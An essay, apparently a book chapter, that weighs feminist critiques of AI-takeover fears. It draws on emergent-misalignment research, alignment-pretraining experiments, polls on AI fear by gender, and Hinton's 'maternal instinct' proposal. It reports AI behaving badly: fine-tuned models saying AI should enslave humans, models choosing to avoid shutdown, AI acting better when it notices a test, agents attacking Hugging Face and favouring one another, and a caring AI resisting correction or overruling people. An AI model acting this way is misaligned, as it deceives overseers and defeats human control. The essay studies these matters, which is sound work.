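The best evidence that a model can learn a wish to dominate comes from an accidental discovery. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for flawed code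 to teach a security class, so the effect depended on what the code suggested about its writer's character.

Goals explain little here, because telling a stranger that humans should be slaves does not help anyone write code. Researchers at OpenAI suggested that the model had taken on a role. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then searched GPT-4o for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. The feature that most strongly influenced the misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

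Their explanation is that a model first learns to imitate the many kinds of people in its training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters are also cruel or dishonest in other ways, so the model starts to behave badly in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that this training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct.

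A feminist critic might expect such a character to be a man. Some of the misaligned models mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning, and Wang and colleagues quote a sexist answer to a question about gender roles. However, none of their labels for the ten most influential features mentions men, women or gender, and most concern sarcasm or fiction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* defines misalignment as malice towards humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so a model that merely expressed a desire for more power would not count. Only about five of the 44 test questions were about power.

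Later studies suggest that there is no single evil character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on different subjects produces different personas, not all of which describe themselves consistently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that misalignment varies from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong.

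The closest evidence for a gendered cause comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied four openly available models and tested features by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's internal state as it writes:

new state = old state + strength × feature

In one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, the feature that produced the most misalignment was labeled "prescriptive gender morality", which roughly means views about how men and women should behave. Steering with it made 35% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 27.5% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The test asked eight questions equally often, and only one was about gender roles, so the feature must have affected answers on other subjects too.

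This result should interest people who make the construction claim, but it is limited. The strongest features in the other three models concerned a harmful jailbreak character, propagandistic praise and a Machiavellian strategist. Vetter and colleagues also turned down the gender feature in misaligned versions of Gemma 2, but this did not reliably remove the misalignment. Turning down a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to about 1%. So a feature can cause misalignment when researchers amplify it without being the usual cause. Amplifying the gender feature may also have produced answers that were misaligned because they were sexist, which is bad but different from trying to take over.

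The same study searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features. It found many fictional villains and much writing about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. These accounts describe domination without approving of it, and removing them from training data would remove victims' testimony. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the human-written pages, the models mostly became incoherent, and at most 4.58% of answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same pages produced more misalignment, up to 10.83%, with much less incoherence. In these experiments, then, exposure to writing about domination was not enough to cause much misalignment. However, the researchers added the pages after the models' original training, and such writing might have more effect if it were included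 from the start.

### Do stories about dangerous AI come true?

People who consider AI takeover a harmful fantasy sometimes add that it could be self-fulfilling, because models are trained on text about it. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained four small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations with two options, such as accepting shutdown or avoiding it. The figures show how often the models chose the harmful option. The stories added to the training text covered situations like those in the first column but not those in the second.

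| Training text | Situations like those in the added stories | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The table supports the view that what people write about AI affects how a model behaves. Removing that writing made the models less inclined to choose the harmful option, though they still chose it quite often. Adding stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over to other situations. A model choosing at random would be wrong half the time, so 45% and 51% may reflect the model's weakness as much as its character, and the drop to 9% is much more impressive.

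All the models then received the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad stories also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. In some other versions, where they added the bad stories near the end of the first stage of training, the harmful effect lasted.

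The experiment gives little support to people who want AI-risk researchers to stop discussing takeover, because many of the good stories openly described an AI that considered a harmful act and decided against it. Critics who want new stories about AI have a better case, as long as the stories show machines making difficult choices well. But the models were far weaker than current commercial ones, and they chose between written options rather than taking actions.

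The results also count against the hoaxers' claim about control. In one test, a model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' rules or to the model's own values. In the good stories, AIs chose the equivalent of the developers' rules. If teaching a machine to accept human control taught it to dominate, the model trained on these stories should have become worse.

### An experiment on gender and power

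No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing the gender in a model's training text, or the gender of the character it plays, affects whether the model seeks power. Several studies have tested part of this. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) had models play romantic partners and found that those playing men chose anger more often in one test, and that husbands chose it more often than boyfriends. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) assigned agents a gender, race, religion or profession and found that this changed how well they performed tasks, although the effect on technical work was usually small.

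*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) comes closest to separating the effects of masculinity from those of a bad character. Models playing men wrote more stereotyped stories than models playing women. But traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy changed the stories more than gender did, and they had a larger effect on male characters. This suggests that gender and manipulative traits could interact, but the study measured stereotyping, which a model can produce without having a goal of controlling anyone.

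Most tyrants in history books are men, so a model that learns to imitate tyrants will probably also learn that they are usually male. Finding masculine language in a power-seeking model would therefore not show that masculinity caused the power-seeking. To test that, researchers would have to vary gender and tyranny separately, changing each while holding the other constant.

Researchers could take copies of one partly trained model and train each on a different set of stories. In one set, men would seize control of an organisation, and in another, women would do so in almost the same words. A third set would show men sharing control, and a fourth would show women sharing it. If only the tyranny affected the model, the copies trained on male and female tyrants would seek power equally. If the characters' being male also had an effect, the copy trained on male tyrants would seek more power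 than the one trained on female tyrants, and the copy trained on cooperative men might seek more than the one trained on cooperative women.

This would test the effect of the characters' sex, but most feminist theorists are concerned with norms that women can hold too. A second comparison should therefore use stories in which nobody seizes power. Half would present mastery, detachment and self-sufficiency as admirable, and half would present care and depending on others that way, with characters of both sexes in each. If the construction claim is right, the stories about mastery should make the model more likely to seek power. This comparison matters more, because adding stories about domination would only show that models can learn domination from stories about it.

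Researchers could measure the result with situations in which a model must choose between finishing its task and obeying a person who tells it to stop, and with requests that would give someone more power. *PowerBench* (2026) contains such requests and compares how models respond when the requester is a human or another AI. When the requester's identity changed the answer to a power-shifting request, the change was towards refusing the AI in 71% to 76% of cases. These models did not favour AIs over humans, at least in conversation, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face readily helped one another.

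The researchers would need to retest each model after safety training, since Tice and colleagues found that this can remove or even reverse an effect. They should also measure sexism and general ability separately, because a model might become more sexist without seeking power, or seek less power only because it had become worse at planning. They would have to repeat the training several times to check that the differences weren't due to chance. A laboratory could limit the cost by reusing one model instead of paying for a full training run each time, since Tice and colleagues obtained large effects by adding stories in a final stage of only about 1 billion tokens.

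The same experiment can test the goal explanation if half the trials use a task the model can complete honestly and half use one it can't. If the impossible tasks produced far more attempts to gain power than any of the stories did, developers would do better to fix their tests and supervision than to change their models' training text. If the stories about mastery made a large difference even when the model could complete the task honestly, AI-risk researchers would have to take the construction claim much more seriously than they have.

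## Whether men fear superintelligence more than women, and whether it matters

Polls can help test the projection claim, since it is partly about people. If men fear an AI takeover because they attribute their own wish to dominate to machines, they should fear it more than women do. Polls so far haven't found this difference. Women worry more than men about AI in general, and about as much as men that it will end the human race.

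### What men and women tell pollsters

The largest surveys come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. It put the same question to 1,013 AI experts. For *The gender gap in AI* (2026), Pew asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and whether AI was advancing too quickly.

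The polling firm YouGov has asked about extinction, which Pew did not do in these questions. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a poll of 1,132 US citizens that March. It asked them to select any feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and to say how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". A second YouGov poll that August, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,128 people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list.

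| Respondents | Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 55% |
| US adults, February 2026 | AI's impact on society will be negative | 36% | 43% |
| US adults, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |
| US citizens, March 2025 | "Concerned" about advances in AI | 41% | 52% |
| US citizens, March 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% | 37% |
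| US citizens, August 2025 | Robots or AI are among the likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | 17% |
| US AI experts, August–October 2024 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 11% | 24% |

YouGov gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points for its whole March sample. Men and women are each about half the sample, so the margin for the difference between them is about twice as large, or 8 points. The 11-point gap in general concern is therefore probably real. The one-point gap on extinction could easily be due to chance, and men might be a few points more afraid than women, but probably not much more.

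Women were more likely than men (18% against 12%) to say they were unsure how concerned they were about extinction. Among the rest, 41% of men and 45% of women were concerned.

Fear of extinction has grown since then. YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned about it in June 2025, up from 37% in March. A year later, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters considered extinction by AI likely, although only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Both reports give these figures for men and women together. A gap between men and women could have opened during 2026, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, but finding out would require a new poll.

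The difference in general worry also appears outside the United States. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that across 25 countries, women were among the groups particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. When King's College London (2026) surveyed British university students in April, more than half of the men agreed that AI is positive for humanity, but fewer than four in ten of the women did.

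Women's greater worry about AI does not seem to come from using it less, because their expectations barely changed as their use nearly caught up with men's. In 2024, 39% of American men and 28% of women told Pew that they had used a chatbot. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women were using them. In 2024, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. In 2026, 22% of men and 11% of women expected it to have a positive effect on society.

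In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) suggest that the influence may run the other way. They analysed two British government surveys from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents, and found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Views on AI's risks to society also predicted use better among women than among men. The surveys questioned different people each year, so they cannot show that worry causes women to avoid using AI. Stephany and Duszynski add that men's lower level of worry is not automatically the correct one. Women may be responding sensibly to harms that nobody has dealt with.

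### Experts, and the people who study AI risk

The gap in general worry is wider among experts. In Pew's survey, female experts were more than twice as likely as male experts to be more concerned than excited about AI. Only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 63% of the men. Pew surveyed people who had written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 AI conferences, and the results represent only those who replied. The conferences covered ethics and social science as well as engineering, so if more of the women worked on ethics, differences in field may explain part of the gap.

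It is unclear whether male and female experts differ on extinction as they do on AI in general, because the main results of the best-known survey do not compare men's answers with women's. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran that survey in late 2023 and received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. The wording of the question evidently matters a good deal, since the median rose to 10% among researchers whose version named human inability to control AI as the cause, even though that is only one of the ways the disaster could happen.

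Most people who build AI are men. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded, reported that women made up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. These figures are old. Pew's results allow a rough and more recent estimate for its own experts, because 47% of them were more excited than concerned, including 53% of the men and 30% of the women. If m is the proportion of men, then:

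53m + 30(1 − m) = 47

This gives m ≈ 0.74, so about three-quarters of the respondents were men. Pew did not design the survey to measure the make-up of the field, and its list of conferences probably brought in a larger share of women than the laboratories employ.

Nobody has taken a census of AI-risk researchers. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed people who work on alignment and reported about nine men for every woman. Its sample of just over a hundred volunteers would have included only about a dozen women, too few to usefully compare men's and women's views.

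The make-up of the field explains much of why the familiar warnings come from men. A group of 1,000 experts like Pew's would have 740 men and 260 women. If 11% of the men and 24% of the women are more concerned than excited, about 81 men and 62 women would be worried. A newspaper that quoted the worried experts at random would quote more men, even though each woman was about twice as likely to be worried. The same group would include about 392 male enthusiasts and 78 female ones, so men would make up a much larger share of the enthusiasts than of the worried.

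Women have also made important contributions to the case for AI risk:

- **Katja Grace** started the expert surveys at AI Impacts, and in 2022 published a long list of weaknesses in the usual argument for existential risk.
- **Ajeya Cotra** estimated when transformative AI might arrive from the computing power needed to train it. In 2022 she argued that rewarding a model for human approval would teach it to deceive the people who judge it, and could end in a takeover.
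- **Victoria Krakovna** collected dozens of cases in which AI systems satisfied the letter of their instructions and defeated the purpose. With János Kramár, she later studied when the results of Alexander Turner's theorem on power-seeking would carry over to trained agents.
- **Anca Dragan** was one of four authors of the 2017 paper behind Stuart Russell's argument for robots that are uncertain about what their owners want.
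- **Beth Barnes** founded METR, the organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

A critic can reply that most of these women joined a field whose questions men had already chosen. That is true of the questions that came from Bostrom and Omohundro, and women can hold a masculinist outlook. But if the projection claim is about an outlook rather than about men, its defenders need another way to test it. They could use a standard psychological questionnaire to measure how far people think some groups should dominate others, and see whether those who favour domination are more afraid of being dominated by AI.

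### The white-male effect

Research on other dangers gives some idea of what that test might find. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey of 1,512 Americans who rated the risk to the public from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, cigarettes and medical X-rays. White men gave consistently lower ratings than white women, non-white women and non-white men. Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported much the same result in 2000 from a survey of about 1,200 people. The pattern became known as the white-male effect.

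The difference came largely from about 30% of the white men in the 1994 survey, who considered nearly all the risks very small. The other white men were much closer to everyone else. The men who saw little risk were richer, better educated and more conservative. They also trusted experts and officials more, and were less interested in making society more equal.

Researchers had often explained women's greater concern by biology, or by their role in caring for children. But either explanation would predict a similar gap between non-white men and women, and that gap was small. Another explanation was that women knew less science. Richard Barke and colleagues tested this in 1997 by surveying scientists, and found that the women still saw more risk in nuclear technology than the men did.

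Flynn and colleagues thought power was a better explanation. White men run and gain most from many of the industries that produce these hazards, so the hazards seem manageable to them. Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a variant in 2007, arguing that people resist seeing an activity as dangerous if their standing depends on it. In their survey of 1,800 Americans, white men who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were particularly unworried about guns and pollution.

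This research predicts that men will worry less about AI than women, and that men with a stake in the technology will worry least. Pew's results fit this prediction well but fit the projection claim badly, because the men most comfortable with hierarchy would have the strongest wish to dominate and so should project it most. But Kahan's theory allows an exception. Unlike a polluting factory, a superintelligence would threaten the standing of powerful men, so the motive that makes them calm about pollution might make them afraid of being overtaken.

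A defender of the projection claim can make a better argument from the polls on extinction. Men are usually less worried than women, so if they are equally worried about extinction, something must be raising men's fear of that outcome in particular. In YouGov's March poll, women were 11 points ahead of men on general concern but only one point ahead on extinction. Projection could account for that 10-point difference.

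The August poll is a better test of this idea, because respondents could choose only three causes of extinction, however worried they were in general. If men saw a special threat in machines, they would have chosen AI more often than women did. Men and women chose it about equally often, and the same was true of pandemics and climate change. The only clear difference was that 27% of men and 17% of women chose a meteor or asteroid, which has no mind for men to project an alpha-male psychology onto. Projection could still have an effect of a few percentage points, which a poll of this size would miss.

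YouGov did not publish separate results for white men, so it is also hard to say whether the white-male effect applies to AI extinction. White and Black respondents to the March poll differed little in overall concern (37% and 40%), but 12% of white respondents and 23% of Black respondents were very concerned. The second difference is suggestive at best, because the poll had only 155 Black respondents.

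### What a gap would prove

Even if a better poll found that men were much more afraid of superintelligence than women, concluding from this that the men were wrong would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from. A man who learned his fear of dogs from a film may still be right that a particular dog is dangerous.

Philosophers have a more careful argument from origins, called a debunking argument. Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If you learn that someone gave you this pill, you should stop trusting your belief, because you would hold it whatever had happened at Waterloo. Guy Kahane (2011) set out the general form. The first premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the second is that this process does not track the truth. If both are true, and the person has no other grounds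 for the belief, it is unjustified.

A little probability shows how far such an argument can go. When a man tells you he is afraid of AI, you should revise the odds that the danger is real like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance he would be afraid if the danger were real ÷ chance he would be afraid if it were not)

Suppose you start with odds of 1 to 9 that the danger is real, which is a 10% chance. If he would be twice as likely to be afraid when the danger was real as when it was not, his fear raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If his upbringing would have made him equally afraid either way, the odds stay at 1 to 9. A completely successful debunking argument therefore removes his fear as evidence, but it does not lower the odds below where they started or affect any other evidence you have.

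The critics would first have to establish that men's fear comes from projection, and their evidence is mostly interpretation of stories and speeches. They would also have to show that AI-risk researchers have no other grounds for concern. Russell's coffee robot is a problem for them, because anyone can check the calculation without feeling afraid. The argument is more effective against numbers such as Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% that "we all die". That figure comes from judgements about how competent people will be and how soon machines will improve, not from a calculation, and temperament and the people one spends time with can easily affect those judgements.

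The same argument applies to men who dismiss the danger. Steven Pinker, Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen are men, as are Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell. If some men are calm about nuclear waste, guns and pollution, their calm about AI is weak evidence about its danger, because they would probably have been calm anyway. LeCun was also working for a company with a large investment in AI when he told Russell that nobody would be stupid enough to omit the safeguards. There is at least survey evidence for a process that makes men complacent about technology, while the critics have no such evidence for projection. But it would be unfair to assume that LeCun belongs to the unworried 30%, and the surveys cannot show whether white men underestimate most risks or other people overestimate them. That would require comparing the ratings with the harm each hazard causes, which is impossible for a catastrophe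 that has not happened.

Debunking can thus weaken the testimony of both sides without affecting their arguments. *Why They Disagree* used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about causes. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what current AI can do, but differed over how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can bear on both questions regardless of who is speaking. However, the study covers only the reasons people gave in public, and debunkers are interested in the reasons they left unstated.

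A standpoint theorist would say that all this misses her point, because she is worried about ideas that nobody in the field has thought of, and the genetic fallacy is a mistake in judging ideas that somebody has already proposed. If nearly everyone in a field has had a similar life, they may test their hypotheses honestly and still leave out the right one, so her argument does not require any of their beliefs to be false.

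People who fear AI may have such gaps. A researcher who has always been expected to take charge may picture loss of control as a contest between a machine and the person trying to switch it off. Someone who has spent years depending on benefit offices or hospital software may think first of people losing control gradually, until officials can no longer explain or overrule the system. AI-risk researchers now study this passive loss of control, but a more varied group might have done so sooner.

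People who dismiss the fear may also overlook things. Pinker and LeCun reasoned that engineers routinely build safety into cars and kitchen appliances, and would do the same for AI. But for decades, car makers and regulators relied mainly on crash-test dummies modelled on men. Dipan Bose and colleagues calculated in 2011 that a woman wearing a seat belt had 47% higher odds of serious injury than a man in a comparable crash. A woman who knows this has a reason to doubt that ordinary safety engineering protects everybody, and that reason may not have occurred to LeCun. Car makers could at least study the crashes and redesign the cars, but Yampolskiy argues that there would be no second chance with a superintelligence. If he is right, engineers would have to find whatever they had overlooked before they switched it on.

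## Care instead of control: proposals and objections

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that if engineers get only one chance to shape a superintelligence, they should make it care about people, because he doubts they could control it afterwards. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". Some feminists share his doubts about control, but many dislike his choice of motherhood as the alternative.

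### Why Hinton chose a mother and baby

Hinton explained his reasoning most fully to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He thinks a kill switch would be useless because a machine better than people at persuasion could talk whoever controls the switch out of using it, for example by explaining that the electricity would fail and people would starve. He is also sceptical about aligning AI with human values, because people disagree about those values so deeply that he compares the task to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles.

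He then looked for a case in which something much less intelligent controls something much more intelligent, and the only one he knows is a baby controlling its mother. A mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she cares about it. Hinton wants engineers to do for AI what evolution did for mothers, so that it cares more about us than about itself. Such a machine could rewrite its code to stop caring, but he argues that it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts because the baby would suffer. If one AI mother went bad, the others would have to restrain it.

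Hinton said that technology executives imagine themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant executive assistant, "probably female", who does the work while they take the credit. He called their wish to stay in charge "a sort of classic male view of the world". Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn of an AI takeover, therefore sees the usual plan for preventing it as masculine. But he does not share Pinker's hope that AI might simply develop along "female lines", because he thinks engineers would have to build care into it.

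He has since repeated the proposal without adding much detail. In Toronto in spring 2026, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) reports that in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, he said people would not keep control of such systems just by outthinking them. In October, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he warned of a "Volkswagen effect", according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He meant that an AI might behave better when it notices a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. This is also a problem for his own plan, because an AI could act like a loving mother until nobody could stop it.

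The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him. Boran (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that she called for "human-centred AI" that preserves human dignity and agency. When the two shared a panel in August 2026, Li objected to both "doomerism" and utopian talk, and described AI as a double-edged tool. People don't need a tool to care about them, but Hinton made his proposal for the case in which AI stops being a tool, so he and Li disagree more about what AI will become than about whether it should be maternal.

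### The case against control

Feminist criticism of control is much older than Hinton's remark about the male view of the world. In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood described a master who relies on women, servants and the land but treats them as background so that he can think of himself as independent. A critic can find the same pattern in a company that increasingly hands its work to AI and calls the AI safe as long as it obeys. The company plans to keep AI from dominating people by dominating the AI, which works only while people are stronger.

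Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, makes a related complaint, calling the usual idea of AI safety "vertical" because its goal is to align one superintelligent system once and for all. Tang prefers many limited systems, each serving one community.

Relationships of dependence offer another way to think about safety. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that moral philosophers had written mostly about agreements between equals, although everyone starts life by trusting somebody far more powerful. She did not think all such trust was good. Her test was, roughly, whether the trust would survive if each side learned what the other was relying on. A marriage fails this test if the husband trusts his wife to stay only because she is too frightened to leave. A company that relies on its model not recognising a safety test is in a similar position.

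Baier's test gives good reason not to expect lasting safety from fear or secrecy, but little reason to give up off switches. People who depend on others especially need a way to stop them. A woman in a nursing home should be able to get a cruel nurse dismissed precisely because she relies on the staff to wash and feed her. Treating a machine with respect also would not remove its reasons to resist. Russell's coffee robot would still disable its off switch if its owner were polite to it. If AI systems turn out to have interests, controlling them may wrong them, but releasing them could still be dangerous.

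### What care ethicists mean by care

The ethics of care is a moral theory that starts from relations of dependence and responsibility rather than rules or rights. It owes much to the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). At the time, psychologists scored children's moral development with questions such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that his dying wife needs but he cannot afford. Jake, aged eleven, said yes, because a life is worth more than property. Amy, also eleven, thought that Heinz should not steal and his wife should not die, so he ought to talk to people and find some other way. She got a lower score. Gilligan argued that Amy had understood the problem differently, as one about how people could meet their responsibilities to one another.

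In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher Nel Noddings argues that care is incomplete until the person receiving it responds to it as care. If a teacher works hard for her pupils but they feel that she never listens, her care is incomplete, however good her intentions are.

Sara Ruddick treated mothering as work that teaches people to think in a certain way. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), she argued that whoever does this work, including a man, has to keep a child alive, help it grow and prepare it to live among other people. These demands often conflict, as when a child wants to climb a tree, which could help it grow but could also injure it.

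The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into stages. Someone has to notice a need, take responsibility for it, do the work, and then find out from the recipient whether it helped. Even a devoted carer who skips the last stage may keep giving the wrong help.

### Is there a maternal instinct?

The maternal "instincts" Hinton invokes fit poorly with Ruddick's view of mothering as work. In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré objects that mothers often bond with a baby over time. Dupré also quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who thinks that men constructed the idea of automatic maternal tenderness and called it science.

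In her lectures *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (2001) concludes that mothers have inborn responses to babies, but that poverty, isolation and other circumstances affect how they act on them. She rejects both the old belief that mothers love automatically and the opposite belief that they only learn to. She observes that monkey and ape mothers very rarely abandon a baby, and may carry even a dead one for days, while human mothers vary much more. According to police statistics, 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780 were breastfed by another woman. About 80% survived if the nurse lived with the family, but only 60–70% did if their parents sent them away under a contract, and those were among the luckier ones. Most of the mothers belonged to working families that needed their labour to keep a shop or other business going.

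Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect this. Under a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours helping a relative when:

r × B > C

Here r is how closely the two are related, B is the benefit to the relative's reproduction, and C is the cost to the helper's own. For a mother and child, r is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost for selection to favor helping. Natural selection therefore has not produced mothers who put each baby first whatever the cost to their own reproduction. Hinton wants engineers to make something more reliable than mothers, the only example he has.

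In *Are we still human if robots help raise our babies?*, Hrdy also discusses how shared childcare shaped the human brain over millions of years. Hinton's idea that AI mothers would restrain one another fits this history better than the idea of a single devoted mother, though copies of one system would probably share its faults.

### Who has to do the caring

Boran, who called Hinton's metaphor sexist, also objected that when a patriarchal society builds something dangerous, its imagined solution is to "bolt a woman onto it". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, had similarly described the plan as giving AI the qualities of "traditional femininity". Hinton mocks executives who want a female assistant, but he proposes a female guardian who is supposed to put everyone else first and never leave the role.

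He could answer much of this by saying "parental" instead. Ruddick thought men could do maternal work, and nothing in his argument requires the machine to be a woman. The change would make the proposal less sexist but no easier to carry out.

Companies can also use the language of care to sell products, which Green, Macaskill and Steffeney call "care-washing" in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*. They point out that Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to show genuine care, while other firms sell digital companions and wellbeing assistants. A product that uses this language may keep a lonely person using it when it would be more caring to send them to someone else. They also find it ironic that powerful, male-dominated companies are borrowing the moral authority of carers, many of them women, whom society has long undervalued. If governments expect AI to meet the need for care,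 carers may get even less money and help.

### What a caring machine could still do wrong

Somebody would have to decide what counts as care and then train a machine to provide it. Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine could presumably act for someone's good without hormones, but engineers cannot copy the mechanism that makes mothers do so. They would have to rely on training, and Alexander Turner warned that a model rewarded for something may not adopt it as a goal.

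A commenter in the forum discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* adds that instincts are easy to exploit. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its size because the chick's gaping mouth and loud calls trigger the bird's urge to feed. An AI trained to respond to signs of human distress and delight might likewise prefer an artificial creature that showed stronger signs of these than real people do.

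Hinton's point that an AI mother would not want to stop caring is sound, since it is a case of instrumental convergence, but it applies equally to a slightly wrong version of care. A machine that cared about our survival but not our freedom would resist correction to protect us.

Even a machine that cared about the right things might overrule us. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, discusses the writer Brian Christian's point that a carer often acts against what someone wants at the moment, for their own good. According to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, a good carer also helps the other person become independent. Children grow up and can argue with their mothers as equals, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto said that the machine should want humans to realise their "full but rather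 limited potential".

Feminists have a particular reason to be uneasy about this arrangement. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft argued that women could not be free while they depended on men's favour, even if their husbands were kind. Hinton likes his model partly because "you can't fire your mother", but Wollstonecraft would have objected to it for that reason.

A mother may also favour her own child, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face favoured one another. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Egan that those agents were amoral and that developers should make AI care about humanity, but developers could also train an AI to care only about its owner or its fellow agents. An AI that cared about everybody would still face the problem Hinton compared to two lines at right angles whenever the people it cared for disagreed.

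The analogy is also weak because a baby does not design its mother. Natural selection produced maternal behaviour over a very long time, and countless babies died along the way. Engineers could not risk so many failures with a superintelligence. Bruno Latour wanted makers to be good parents to their creations, whereas Hinton wants the creation to be the parent, so its makers would have to raise it properly before it could look after them.

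### Russell's uncertain machine

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes building in something more modest than love. His machine learns people's preferences from what they do, and it lets them switch it off because it is unsure what they want. In the poisoned coffee example, the owner always knows when to stop the robot, but real people sometimes misjudge what is good for them.

The machine's willingness to be corrected therefore depends on how good it thinks their judgement is. Suppose a robot looks after an old man and is deciding whether to lock his front door at night. It thinks there is a 0.8 chance that this would be worth 10 to him, because he might wander out and fall, and a 0.2 chance that it would be worth −20, because he would be miserable shut in. Leaving the door unlocked is worth 0. The robot can lock the door without asking, or ask him and do as he says. If q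 is the chance that he gives the answer that is really best for him, the expected values are:

- Locking without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Asking: 0.8 × 10 × q − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − q) = 12q − 4

The robot asks the old man before acting only if 12q − 4 is greater than 4, that is, if q is above 2/3. Suppose it has watched him for months and is 99% sure that he would be better off with the door locked. The same calculation then gives 9.7 for locking without asking and 10.1q − 0.2 for asking, so the robot asks only if q is above about 98%. It can therefore stop consulting him even if his judgement is as good as ever.

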